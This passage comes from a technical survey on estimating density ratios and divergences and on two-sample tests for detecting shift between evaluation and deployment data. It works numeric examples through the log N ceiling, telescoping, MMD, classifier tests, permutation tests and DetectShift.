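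The other half of the formula, the average of log r over deployment points, has little sampling error. With 1,000 points, its standard error is only 0.13 at m = 4. But this average alone cannot be used to detect a critic that is too high. Multiplying the estimated ratio by 1,000 wherever deployment inputs lie adds 6.9 nats to the average, and only the average over P could show that the new ratio is impossible. If the evaluation sample has no points in that region, the error goes undetected.

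Song and Ermon reduce the variance by clipping each value of exp(T) in the average over P to between exp(−τ) and exp(τ). In the running example with m = 4 and τ = 5, this prevents rare, enormous errors and cuts the standard error of the average from 94 to 0.15. It also lowers the average's expected value from 1 to 0.32, a bias that more samples do not remove. The Donsker-Varadhan expression therefore rises to 9.1 nats and is no longer a lower bound.

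They also suggest checks that do not require knowing the true divergence. One is additivity, which means that two independent copies of the same problem should have twice the divergence of one. On images, estimators that fit a critic failed this check when the mutual information was high. The company could run a version of it by joining its questions into random pairs, without using any question twice, and checking whether the estimate doubles. Pairing halves the number of examples, so part of any shortfall could come from the smaller sample.

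### Why this agrees with the convergence rates

The KL estimators in the previous section have error that shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), which is compatible with needing exponentially many samples to certify a large divergence. The rate applies to a fixed pair or class of distributions as n grows, whereas the log N ceiling limits how large a value one can certify with a given n.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that r has an upper limit, C. This implies that KL is at most log C, because KL is an average of log r. Anyone who makes this assumption therefore rules out larger shifts before seeing any data, and drops the premise that the guarantee covers every pair of distributions. The limit also controls the variance, since chi-squared equals E_Q[r] − 1 and cannot exceed C − 1. The standard error of the average of r is then at most √(C/n). This bound falls as n^(−1/2), but it is small only when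 n is much larger than C, which is at least exp(KL).

The table also shows that four times as many points halve the standard error at every value of m, but the error being halved is 0.04 at m = 1 and 94 at m = 4. The constants in Sreekumar and Goldfeld's bound for neural critics similarly depend on the shift, because they depend on a limit on the size of the critic's waves, and a steeper log ratio needs a larger limit.

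Belghazi and colleagues had earlier claimed that MINE, which uses a neural critic, needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially, which seemed to contradict the theorem. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to an error in the proof, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to exp(T) as if it had the same range as the critic's output T. With the error corrected, the number of samples grows exponentially with the limit on the critic's output. A critic needs a wide range of outputs to represent a large log ratio, so large shifts still require exponentially many samples.

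### Errors in the ratio itself

Kitazawa (2024), in *Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, asks how far a fitted ratio g is from r. The measure is the k-th root of E_P[|r − g|^k], which is the average absolute error when k = 1 and the root-mean-square error when k = 2. For data in d dimensions and N points in the smaller sample, the lower bound for large N is

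N^(−1/d) × {(1/L) × exp(((k − 1)/k) × KL(Q||P) − 1) − K × D}

Here L limits how steep or flat log r may be, K is the steepest slope allowed for g, and D is the width of the region that contains the data. When k = 1, the exponential does not depend on the KL divergence. For the root-mean-square error (k = 2), it grows as exp(KL/2), so increasing the divergence from 2 nats to 8 multiplies it by about 20. For k = 3, the same increase multiplies it by about 55. The bound holds for any f-divergence used as the loss, so switching to another one does not avoid it.

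The theorem has two weaknesses, so its formula is best read as a guide to how errors scale. First, if K × D exceeds the first term, the bound is negative and rules out nothing. Second, the theorem covers three or more dimensions but requires log r to change by at least 1/L per unit of distance between any two points. No continuous function can do that throughout a region of two or more dimensions, because it must take the same value at many different points.

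Kitazawa's experiments are firmer evidence. They generated 100 five-dimensional datasets at KL values between 1 and 14 nats and fitted neural networks with two different losses. The average absolute error rose only mildly with KL, while the errors for k = 2 and k = 3 rose steeply, as the formula predicts. At a fixed KL of 3 nats, all three errors grew as the dimension increased from 50 to 200.

Part of this growth comes from the size of r. In the running example, an estimate that is 10% too high everywhere has a root-mean-square error of 0.16 at m = 1 and 298 at m = 4. The two estimates rank the logged questions equally well. But the absolute error matters in any calculation that adds up the ratios, and a few enormous values dominate the sum.

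### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call the failure of classifiers on distant distributions the density-chasm problem. They found that density ratios estimated by a classifier usually worked well up to a KL divergence of about 20 nats and were often badly wrong beyond that.

A classifier trained to tell two samples apart can measure a large shift badly even when neither its function class nor its optimiser is at fault. In one experiment, one sample came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the other from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation 0.000001. The classifier had the correct quadratic form with one unknown coefficient, and a grid search found the value that fitted best. With 10,000 samples, that value was still far from the true one. The KL divergence of the narrow distribution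 from the broad one is 13.3 nats, which exceeds the natural log of 10,000, 9.2. The broad point nearest the centre is typically about 0.0001 away, or roughly a hundred standard deviations of the narrow distribution, so many different coefficients separate the samples almost perfectly and have nearly the same loss.

The error fell very slowly with more data, by about the same amount each time the sample size was multiplied by a constant. Other common classification losses had the same problem.

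The figure of 20 nats comes from particular experiments, and the problem can start at smaller values, as it did here. When a single classifier's estimate does reach 20 nats, it depends on the classifier's functional form, because a distribution-free guarantee of that size would need almost 500 million evaluation points.

### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues replace the one large gap with several small ones. They create intermediate distributions P_1, P_2 and so on between P and Q, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the ratios:

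q/p = (p_1/p) × (p_2/p_1) × … × (q/p_last)

Each point in an intermediate sample combines a randomly paired point x from P and point y from Q into the weighted sum √(1 − α²)x + αy. Increasing α from 0 to 1 moves the sample gradually from P to Q. For discrete data, each intermediate point instead takes some coordinates from x and the rest from y.

In the running example with m = 4, setting α to ¼, ½ and ¾ gives normal distributions with means 1, 2 and 3. Each neighbouring pair has a KL of 0.5 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 1.72, compared with 8 nats and 8.9 million for the original pair. The four log ratios, x − ½, x − 1½, x − 2½ and x − 3½, add up to the true log ratio, 4x − 8.

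On the narrow and broad normal distributions, telescoping with 100 samples did better than a single classifier with 100,000. In a test with 320 correlated variables, telescoping accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats, whereas a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats. Telescoping also recovered a mutual information of about 35 nats between grids of handwritten characters.

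These results exceed anything that could be certified from the samples alone, so they must also depend on an assumption. The bridge between means 0 and 1 is trained on points that mostly lie between −2 and 3, but computing log r for a typical deployment input requires evaluating the bridge at 4. A straight line fitted to the training points extrapolates correctly to 4, but a flexible network may not.

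Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), who include all three inventors of telescoping, object in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* that telescoping creates a distribution shift of its own, between the points used to train each classifier and the points on which it is evaluated. They placed three intermediate distributions between two narrow normal distributions centred at −1 and 1. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on its own training data, but on points from the two original distributions, the individual ratios were wrong, and so was their product.

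### One classifier with more than two classes

Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to tell P, Q and one or more auxiliary distributions apart. It produces a score for each class, h_P(x), h_Q(x) and so on, and with equal weight on the classes

log r(x) = h_Q(x) − h_P(x)

With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, this holds wherever at least one of the distributions has nonzero probability, so an auxiliary distribution that covers both P and Q supplies training points in the gap between them. One auxiliary distribution used for one-dimensional data is the Cauchy distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has much heavier tails.

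They compared this multinomial method with three others, including the invertible features described below. All the distributions here are normal, and the values are in nats.

| Dimensions | True value | One classifier | Telescoping | Invertible features | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 22 | 136 | 15 | 203 |
| 1 | 356 | 20 | 208 | 14 | 360 |
| 40 | 100 | 29 | 34 | 14 | 120 |
| 320 | 80 | 23 | 73 | 9 | 88 |
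| 320 | 240 | 25 | 100 | 11 | 217 |

The single classifier's estimate barely changes with the true value, so an estimate of 22 nats from such a method means only that the shift is large.

The multinomial method came within 20% each time, but its scores were quadratic, the correct form for normal distributions. In one dimension, putting the sample means and variances into the formula for the KL divergence would work as well. A fairer test replaced one or both distributions with heavier-tailed ones (Student's t) and kept the quadratic scores. The estimates were 49 nats for a true value of 51 and 114 for a true value of 103, so the method tolerates some mismatch. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they have no error bounds, that the estimate can be too high or too low, and that the choice of auxiliary distribution greatly affects the result.

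If the auxiliary class is made of weighted sums of two text embeddings, those sums may not be embeddings of any possible question. A classifier could then recognise them because they look artificial, and learn little about the gap between P and Q.

### Invertible features

Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, transform the data before fitting the ratio. They train a normalizing flow on the two samples combined, so that the transformed points together roughly follow a single normal distribution. The map is invertible and multiplies both densities at any given point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio and leaves r unchanged.

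They used the resulting ratios to try to select images with inverted colours from a set of generated digits. When both training sets were the same size, 73% of the selected images had inverted colours, compared with 53% when they estimated the ratios on raw pixels. On a character-recognition task, weighting artificial training images by the ratios gave 78.4% accuracy, compared with 76.5% using raw-pixel ratios.

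Srivastava and colleagues object that an invertible map cannot bring two distributions closer together. It leaves r unchanged, and therefore also every f-divergence, the variance of r under P and the log N ceiling. It can, however, make log r easier for a given classifier to represent. That may explain why the method helps on images, where raw pixels are a poor starting point, but fails on the normal distributions above, where log r was already a simple quadratic. The developers of a competing method reported the unfavourable results.

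### Continuous paths

If the number of intermediate distributions grows without limit, the product of ratios becomes an integral. Let p_t be the density at time t on a path from P at t = 0 to Q at t = 1. Then

log r(x) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂_t log p_t(x) dt

The integrand, called the time score, is the rate at which the log density at x changes along the path. In the running example with m = 4 and p_t the density of N(4t,1), the time score is 4(x − 4t). Its integral from t = 0 to t = 1 is 4x − 8, which equals the log density ratio of N(4,1) to N(0,1).

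The time score is unknown for real data. An earlier method learned it with a loss that requires differentiating the network twice, which is slow. Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, use a simpler target. They fix an endpoint of the path, such as one data point, so that the distribution at time t is normal and its time score has a formula. A network trained by least squares to predict these conditional scores learns their average given x and t, which is the time score of the whole path. They report training several times faster than the earlier method, with equal or better accuracy, and prove bounds on the error.

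Computing the integral can still take hundreds of network evaluations per input. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Step Density Ratio Estimation via Interval-Annealed Secant Alignment*, train a network to output the average of the time score over any interval, so one evaluation over the whole path gives log r. They report competitive accuracy with much less computation.

Even a fast method has to extrapolate. At time t the network learns from points the path produces at that time, but the integral for a deployment input x evaluates the network at that same x for every t. In the example, an input of 4 is typical at t = 1, but at t = 0 only three in 100,000 draws from P exceed it. Sharing one network across all times may help it generalise, but there is little in the samples to check this against.

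### The bounded relative ratio

Another remedy is to measure something smaller. For a chosen w between 0 and 1, the relative ratio compares Q with a mixture of Q and P:

r_w = q/(wq + (1 − w)p) = r/(wr + 1 − w)

The relative density ratio divides one density, q, by a mixture that gives q weight w and the other density, p, weight 1 − w. It never exceeds 1/w, and it stays finite even where p is zero. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* uses this ratio to detect changes. When w = 1/N, where N is the number of samples, the denominator is the mixture from McAllester and Stratos's proof. A larger w lowers the bound, which makes the target quantity small enough to estimate from the samples.

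The variance of the relative ratio r_w under the mixture is at most 1/w − 1. With w = 0.1 and 1,000 points from the mixture, the average of r_w therefore has a standard error below 0.1, however large the shift. A classifier trained on equal numbers of evaluation and deployment inputs gives an estimate of r_w for w = ½, equal to twice the classifier's predicted probability that an input comes from deployment.

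The method requires no assumption about the shape of r, but it estimates the KL divergence of Q from the mixture instead of the ordinary KL divergence. The divergence from the mixture is at most log(1/w), or 2.3 nats for w = 0.1. In the running example, it rises only from 2.1 nats at m = 4 to 2.3 at m = 8, while the ordinary KL rises from 8 to 32. Converting r_w back to r restores the difficulty, because small errors in r_w become large errors in r. If w = 0.1, r_w = 9.90 corresponds to r = 891 and r_w = 9.95 to r = 1,791, so an error of half a percent in r_w roughly doubles the estimate of r.

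### Why detection suffers much less

The shifts that are hardest to measure are usually easy to detect. At m = 4, 97.7% of deployment inputs are above 2, compared with 2.3% of evaluation inputs. The probability that five inputs drawn from the evaluation distribution P would all be above 2 is about 6 in a billion. At m = 8 the shift is even easier to detect, but no distribution-free method could use 1,000 evaluation points to certify that the KL is 32 nats rather than 8. Rhodes and colleagues similarly note that a classifier can separate two samples almost perfectly while estimating the ratio of their densities poorly.

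In the Portuguese example, the company can be sure that its customers have changed. It should report the change in terms that the samples support, such as the share of Portuguese in each sample, the held-out accuracy of a classifier, or a KL of "at least 5.8 nats". A figure such as 40 nats would come from the estimator's assumptions.

Reweighting has no such fallback. Under covariate shift, multiplying each test result by r would in principle turn the test average into a deployment average, but a few test questions would then carry most of the weight, as the next sections discuss. At m = 4, 79% of deployment inputs lie above 3.2, yet half of all tests with 1,000 inputs contain none in that range. In those tests, even knowing r exactly would not reveal how the system performs on such inputs, because the system was never tested on any.

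## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

Large shifts are easy to detect, but a small estimate may only reflect chance differences that the critic has fitted. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each question to the sample containing its closest match, is an extreme case. It matches each question it was fitted to with itself, so it is right every time on those questions, even if P = Q and it would be right only half the time on new ones.

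A two-sample test therefore compares the measured value with the values that would occur if P and Q were the same, an assumption called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a value at least as large as the measured one. If the test raises an alarm whenever the p-value is 5% or less, its false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Fitting and scoring the critic on the same data without allowing for it makes the p-value invalid, a mistake that *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) calls double dipping. Two standard remedies are sample splitting and permutation.

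### Splitting and permuting

To test for a shift, the company can compare the critic's score on held-out data, as used in the earlier estimates, with the score's distribution under the null hypothesis. If the company fits the critic on a random half of each sample, the score on the other halves is an average of independent values, so a normal approximation gives the p-value. This leaves only half the data for the test, which is why *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes split tests as unsuitable for small datasets.

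A permutation test can use all the data for both purposes:

1. Fit the critic on both samples and record its score on the same data.
2. Pool the samples and reassign the labels "evaluation" and "deployment" at random, keeping the number of each.
3. Refit the critic from scratch on the relabelled data and record its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of permuted scores at least as high as the real one)/(B + 1).

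If P = Q, the real labels are one more random assignment. The real score is as likely as any other to be the highest, and it falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any critic and any sample size, because every refitted critic overfits as much as the original. With 99 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

The refitting is essential because a critic fitted only once, to the real labels, may have memorised them. Its score on the same data would then drop under almost any other labelling, so the test would nearly always signal a shift. Refitting a large network 99 times takes a lot of compute, but one can combine the two remedies by fitting the critic on the first halves and permuting only the labels of the second halves. Those labels were not used to fit the critic, so it needs no refitting. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki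 and colleagues, 2022) uses this combination.

### The classifier test

The simplest score is a classifier's accuracy. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the use of classifiers in two-sample tests to Friedman, who proposed comparing a classifier's scores on the two samples. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) studies the version that trains the classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest.

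When the held-out set has equal numbers from each sample, a classifier's expected accuracy under the null hypothesis is ½. Its accuracy on n held-out points is then roughly normal with a standard error of 1/(2√n). Suppose a classifier correctly identifies the source of 54% of 1,000 held-out questions, 500 from each sample. The standard error is 0.0158, so the accuracy is about 2.5 standard errors above chance, which gives a p-value of about 0.006.

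Accuracy also measures the size of the shift. Let A be the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to deployment. It is right on a share Q(A) of deployment inputs and a share 1 − P(A) of evaluation inputs. The average of these two shares is the balanced accuracy:

½(Q(A) + 1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½(Q(A) − P(A))

The difference Q(A) − P(A) is largest when A is the set where r is above 1, and it then equals the total variation. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + total variation)/2. For the Spanish questions, where the total variation is 0.20, the best possible balanced accuracy is 60%. An accuracy of 54% corresponds to a total variation of 0.08, but the true value may be higher because the classifier may not be the best possible. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that this estimate falls short of the true total variation by exactly twice the classifier's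 excess error.

Balanced accuracy matters when the samples differ in size. If the company pools 4,000 logged questions with 1,000 test questions, a classifier that labels every question "deployment" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

The power of the test depends on the classifier's true accuracy. According to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs about 150 held-out points if the true accuracy is 60%, about 960 if it is 54% and about 15,500 if it is 51%. Training on more data may raise the accuracy, but it leaves fewer points for the test.

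Accuracy is a poor score when a shift affects only a few inputs. In *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, Michel and Näf (2020) give an example in which P is a 12-dimensional normal distribution, and Q is the same except that 1% of its points come from a cluster further out. They trained a random forest on 10,000 points from each distribution, and labelled a point as Q when its estimated probability of coming from Q passed a cutoff. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, 4,879 of 10,000 points from P and 4,850 of 10,000 points from Q were labelled as Q, and the p-value was 0.65. With a cutoff of 0.7, the counts were 13 and 75, and the p-value fell to 0.0009. At the lower cutoff, random errors on thousands of ordinary points hid the effect of about 100 unusual ones.

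Trying many cutoffs on the held-out data and keeping the best would again use the same data to choose the cutoff and to test it. Michel and Näf provide a bound that accounts for this search. Alternatively, a rank-sum test uses no cutoff and checks whether deployment inputs tend to receive higher scores than evaluation inputs.

A classifier can also succeed by detecting irrelevant differences. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to use the test to judge artificial images, the classifiers distinguished even good-looking ones from real photographs almost perfectly, because the image generator left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. They had to run the test on features from a network trained on natural images instead. The same could happen with customer questions if the website adds a line break to every message and the test questions have none. A significant result would then reflect a real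 difference between the files but no change in what customers ask. Reading the questions that the classifier is most confident about should reveal this problem.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel test does not need a trained classifier. A kernel k(x,y) measures the similarity of two inputs, and the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each distribution with similarity between them:

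MMD² = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] − 2E[k(x,y)]

Here x and x' are independent draws from P, and y and y' are independent draws from Q. MMD is the integral probability metric for functions built from the kernel whose complexity is at most 1. To estimate MMD², replace each expectation with a sample average:

mean of k(x_i, x_j) over pairs i ≠ j + mean of k(y_i, y_j) over pairs i ≠ j − 2 × mean of k(x_i, y_j)

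Leaving out each point's similarity to itself makes the estimate correct on average, though it can be slightly negative when P = Q. The p-value comes from a permutation test. With a fixed kernel, one can calculate all the similarities once and reuse them for every relabelling.

For the Spanish questions, let k be 1 when both questions are in Spanish or neither is, and 0 otherwise. The probability that k is 1 is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 for two test questions, 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 for two logged questions, and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66 for one of each. MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. This kernel depends only on language, so it would miss a change of topic. With a Gaussian kernel on embeddings, exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are the same.

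The bandwidth γ sets the scale of the comparison. If it is much smaller than the typical distance between questions, the similarity of any two different questions is close to 0, and if it is much larger, their similarity is close to 1. The usual choice is the median distance between questions in the pooled sample. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) describes this as a heuristic without a theory of when it works. In the paper's experiments, the median gave the highest power for a shift in the mean of a normal distribution, but larger bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails.

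One can also learn the kernel. A neural network φ turns each input into a short list of features, and the kernel compares φ(x) with φ(y). Using half of the data, one chooses the network and bandwidth that maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, because this ratio largely determines the test's power. The permutation test then uses the other half. A classifier test is nearly a special case of this. If A is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to deployment, and h(x) is 1 for x in A and 0 otherwise, then the kernel h(x)h(y) has an MMD of |Q(A) − P(A)|, which is twice the distance of the balanced accuracy from ½.

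On real data, classifiers have sometimes detected differences more often than MMD with a fixed kernel. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested whether each method could distinguish research papers on different topics, using 500 trials and a 1% false-alarm rate. With 149 held-out papers on learning theory and deep learning, a small neural network detected the difference in every trial, while MMD detected it in 88%. For photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, both methods detected the difference in over 99% of trials.

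### Why power falls in high dimension

Reddi and colleagues found that the power of MMD fell as the dimension rose, at every bandwidth they tried, contrary to a belief that kernel tests work well in any dimension. They kept the KL divergence constant by shifting one coordinate and adding others that did not change. Some earlier experiments had shifted every coordinate by the same amount, so the KL divergence grew with the dimension and the problem became easier.

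As dimension grows, MMD² shrinks, but the error in estimating it does not grow. When two normal distributions differ by one standard deviation in one coordinate, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats in any dimension. With a bandwidth close to the median distance, MMD² falls from about 0.03 in 10 dimensions to about 0.0005 in 768. The unchanged coordinates contribute most of the distance between any two points, so the shifted coordinate hardly affects their similarity.

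Classifier tests lose power too. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) compares a linear classifier with the best possible test for a difference in the means of two normal distributions with the same known covariance. The table applies the paper's formulas to 1,000 points from each distribution, a 5% false-alarm rate and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in one coordinate (0.045 nats). The paper's formula for the classifier counts only half of the held-out points, but the table's figures count all of them.

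| Dimensions | Power of the best test | Power of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 93% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 768 | 32% | 16% |

For small shifts in many dimensions, the classifier needs about 1.8 times as much data as the best test to reach the same power, because it uses half the sample for training and because accuracy doesn't account for how confident each prediction is. For both tests, the required sample size grows like the square root of the dimension. MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the median bandwidth does almost as well as the best test here, because in high dimensions it approximately compares the two mean vectors.

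That advantage holds only for shifts in the mean. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2019) proves that, as the dimension and the sample sizes grow, permutation tests based on distances between points can detect some shifts no more often than they raise false alarms. A low-dimensional representation that preserves the shift can therefore improve power more than switching tests.

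### *Failing Loudly* and later comparisons

Rabanser and colleagues made an early attempt to find which representation and test work best together. They used two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). They altered the deployment images by adding noise, rotating them, removing part of one class or making adversarial changes, and varied the strength of each change, the share of images affected and the number of deployment images. They tested each setting at a 5% significance level on five random splits of the data.

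Some methods tested each coordinate separately with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With K coordinates, they raised an alarm only if at least one p-value was below 0.05/K (the Bonferroni correction). Other methods used MMD, with at most 1,000 deployment images because it takes a lot of computation. The table shows the share of shifts that each method detected, by the number of deployment images.

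| Representation and test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities from an image classifier, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

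The class probabilities came from a network trained to recognise the digits or objects, so the company could reuse a classifier it already had. Using these probabilities worked best overall, even for shifts that were not label shifts. Small changes remained hard to detect. With 10,000 images, the same method detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time.

With only 10 or 100 deployment images, the classifier trained to separate the samples was at a disadvantage because it had to learn from half of them, whereas the image classifier had already learned from at least 40,000 labelled images. The percentages are also averages over a particular mix of artificial shifts, so a different mix could change the ranking. Rabanser and colleagues left language data to future work.

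Trained classifiers have done better in later comparisons. Maia Polo and colleagues drew 500 training and 500 held-out points from each of two normal distributions. Their test, which estimates the KL divergence with a classifier, had about the same power against a shift in one dimension as MMD, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and classifier accuracy. When they added as many as 399 coordinates of pure noise, the KL estimate consistently detected the shift more often than accuracy did, probably because it uses the classifier's predicted probabilities and not only which side of ½ they fall on.

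### Separating the kinds of shift

Maia Polo and colleagues call their software DetectShift. It needs labelled data from both evaluation and deployment, and uses them to estimate how much of a shift lies in the inputs x, in the labels y and in the relation between them. The KL divergence of the pairs (x, y) splits in two ways:

KL of (x, y) = KL of x + KL of y given x = KL of y + KL of x given y

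DetectShift trains two classifiers to distinguish evaluation data from deployment data, one using input-label pairs and the other using inputs alone. It converts their probabilities into likelihood ratios and averages the log ratios over held-out deployment data to estimate the shift in the pairs and in the inputs. For the labels, it can use another classifier or, if there are only a few possible labels, compare their frequencies. Subtracting the input estimate from the pair estimate gives the shift in labels given inputs, and subtracting the label estimate instead gives the shift in inputs given labels.

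In the earlier example, a classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 2% of the others. Here x is the flag and y is the diagnosis. If prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%, the total divergence is 0.15 nats. In the second split, all of it comes from the labels, because the flag rate within each diagnosis has not changed. In the first split, 0.03 nats come from the flags and 0.12 from the diagnosis given the flag, because a flagged patient is now much more likely to have pneumonia.

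DetectShift's test depends on which distribution it compares. For x, y or the (x, y) pairs, it permutes the sample labels freely. For x given y, it permutes them only among points with the same y, which keeps the proportions of the diagnoses in each sample fixed. Both tests control the false-alarm rate exactly if y is discrete and the data are independent. For y given x, DetectShift has to generate artificial values of y from a fitted model of p(y|x), and errors in that model can add false alarms.

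To test this on realistic data, Maia Polo and colleagues introduced label shifts of different sizes into two image datasets and a set of product reviews, using features from large pretrained networks. Except when the shift was very small, DetectShift detected changes in the distributions of y, x, and y given x, but not of x given y, which is the correct result for label shift.

The p-values are more trustworthy than the estimated divergences. DetectShift averages log r over deployment data only, so an overconfident classifier inflates the estimated divergence. The conditional terms are differences between two such estimates and can even be negative. The permutation test for x, y or the (x, y) pairs is still valid, because the same classifier scores every relabelling.

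### A nearest-neighbour test for text

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, propose a test that treats one sample as a reference, as a company might treat its evaluation data. It pools the two samples, finds the k nearest neighbours of each reference point, and counts how many of those neighbours also belong to the reference sample. With n_1 reference points among n points in total, the average count under random relabelling is

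k × n_1(n_1 − 1)/(n − 1)

With 250 points in each sample and k = 1, about 125 reference points should have another reference point as their nearest neighbour if both samples come from the same distribution. If the samples are far apart, all 250 will.

Zakharov and colleagues evaluated the new test on samples of 250 points from each normal distribution, in 2 to 2,500 dimensions. MMD and a classical test of means did best when the means differed. The new test did best when the deployment distribution had a larger variance, while an older test that adds up matches in both samples lost almost all its power.

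In high dimensions, points from the wider distribution are closer to points from the narrower one than to each other. Nearly all 250 reference points and nearly all 250 deployment points then have reference neighbours. The older test adds the matches from both groups, about 250 from the reference points and almost none from the deployment points, so its total is close to the 250 expected with no shift. The new test counts the reference matches separately and gets about 250, when 125 would be expected with no shift.

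By the same reasoning, the test could miss a shift to a narrower deployment distribution, such as when customers all start asking about the same thing. Reference points will then mostly have deployment neighbours, so the count will fall towards 0, and the test raises an alarm only when the count is high. A company could guard against this by running the test again with the samples swapped and halving the p-value threshold for each run.

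They also compared embeddings of scientific abstracts written by people and by GPT-4. Most of the tests rarely missed the difference once the samples were moderately large. However, the new test's false-alarm rate could differ from the intended 5% when its p-value came from a normal approximation. Permuting the labels brought the rate back to about 5% and kept the power high. Permutation is therefore the safer choice for text embeddings, even when a formula for the p-value exists.

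### When questions are not independent

A permutation test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, every assignment of labels to messages is equally likely. Several messages from one customer violate this assumption. Suppose a company compares two months of logs, each containing ten messages from each of 100 customers. Every customer writes in one language, and in each month an average of 10% of customers write in Spanish. If the company treats the 1,000 messages in each month as independent, a test at the 5% level will raise an alarm whenever the share of Spanish differs by more than 2.6 percentage points between the months. But each share depends on only 100 independent customers, so a gap of that size occurs by chance 54% of the time.

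The remedy is to permute whole customers, so that all of a customer's messages get the same label in each permutation. This raises the threshold to about 8 percentage points, which is correct for 100 customers a month. Any split of the data must also keep each customer's messages together.

Comparing logs with an evaluation set is harder, because the evaluation questions may not be grouped by customer. If each question stands alone and each customer in the log contributes ten messages, a question and a customer's set of messages are not interchangeable, so permuting them does not give a valid test. The company could keep one randomly chosen message from each customer. This restores independence, but Q then weights customers equally instead of messages, so someone who writes 50 times counts the same as someone who writes once. Alternatively, the company could fit a classifier on one group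 of customers, average its scores for each customer in another group, and calculate the standard error from the variation between customers.

Neighbouring tokens in a text are also dependent, so Zakharov and colleagues suggest resampling blocks of consecutive tokens instead of single tokens. All these procedures control the false-alarm rate of one test, so a company that repeats the test every week will accumulate false alarms.

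### Significance and size

With enough data, a test will detect any difference that its critic can represent, however small. Michel and Näf point out that two real samples almost never come from exactly the same distribution. If a classifier tells two samples apart with 50.2% accuracy on a million held-out questions, it is four standard errors above chance, but this corresponds to a total variation of only 0.004. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference between the standard training and test images in MNIST, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, a difference with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ that they judged harmless.

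A confidence bound on the size of the shift is more useful than the p-value. With equal numbers of held-out points from each sample, Michel and Näf estimate the total variation as twice the accuracy minus 1, then subtract 1.645 standard errors to get a lower bound with about 95% confidence. For the two results above:

| Held-out questions | Accuracy | Standard errors above chance | Total variation is at least |
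|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% | 2.5 | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.2% | 4.0 | 0.002 |

The less significant result is evidence of a larger shift.

The test can also include a tolerance. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, which checks whether a classifier's probabilities are right, uses the null hypothesis that a distance is below some value δ instead of exactly zero. If the company ignores any total variation up to 0.05, the accuracy to beat is 52.5% instead of 50%. A result of 54% on 1,000 questions is then only 0.9 standard errors above the threshold, which is not enough to raise an alarm. If the true accuracy is 54%, the company needs about 6,900 held-out questions for an 80% chance of detecting a shift above its tolerance. It should choose δ before seeing the data, based on how large a shift would matter to the evaluation result.

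The total variation could be 0.05 or more even if the procedure raises no alarm. To support the claim that it is below 0.05, the company can check that the procedure usually detects planted shifts slightly larger than 0.05.

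## Monitoring deployment data as they arrive

A two-sample test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single run. If the company tests each day's log against fresh evaluation questions for 30 days and nothing has changed, the probability of no false alarms is 0.95^30, or 21%, so the probability of at least one is 79%.

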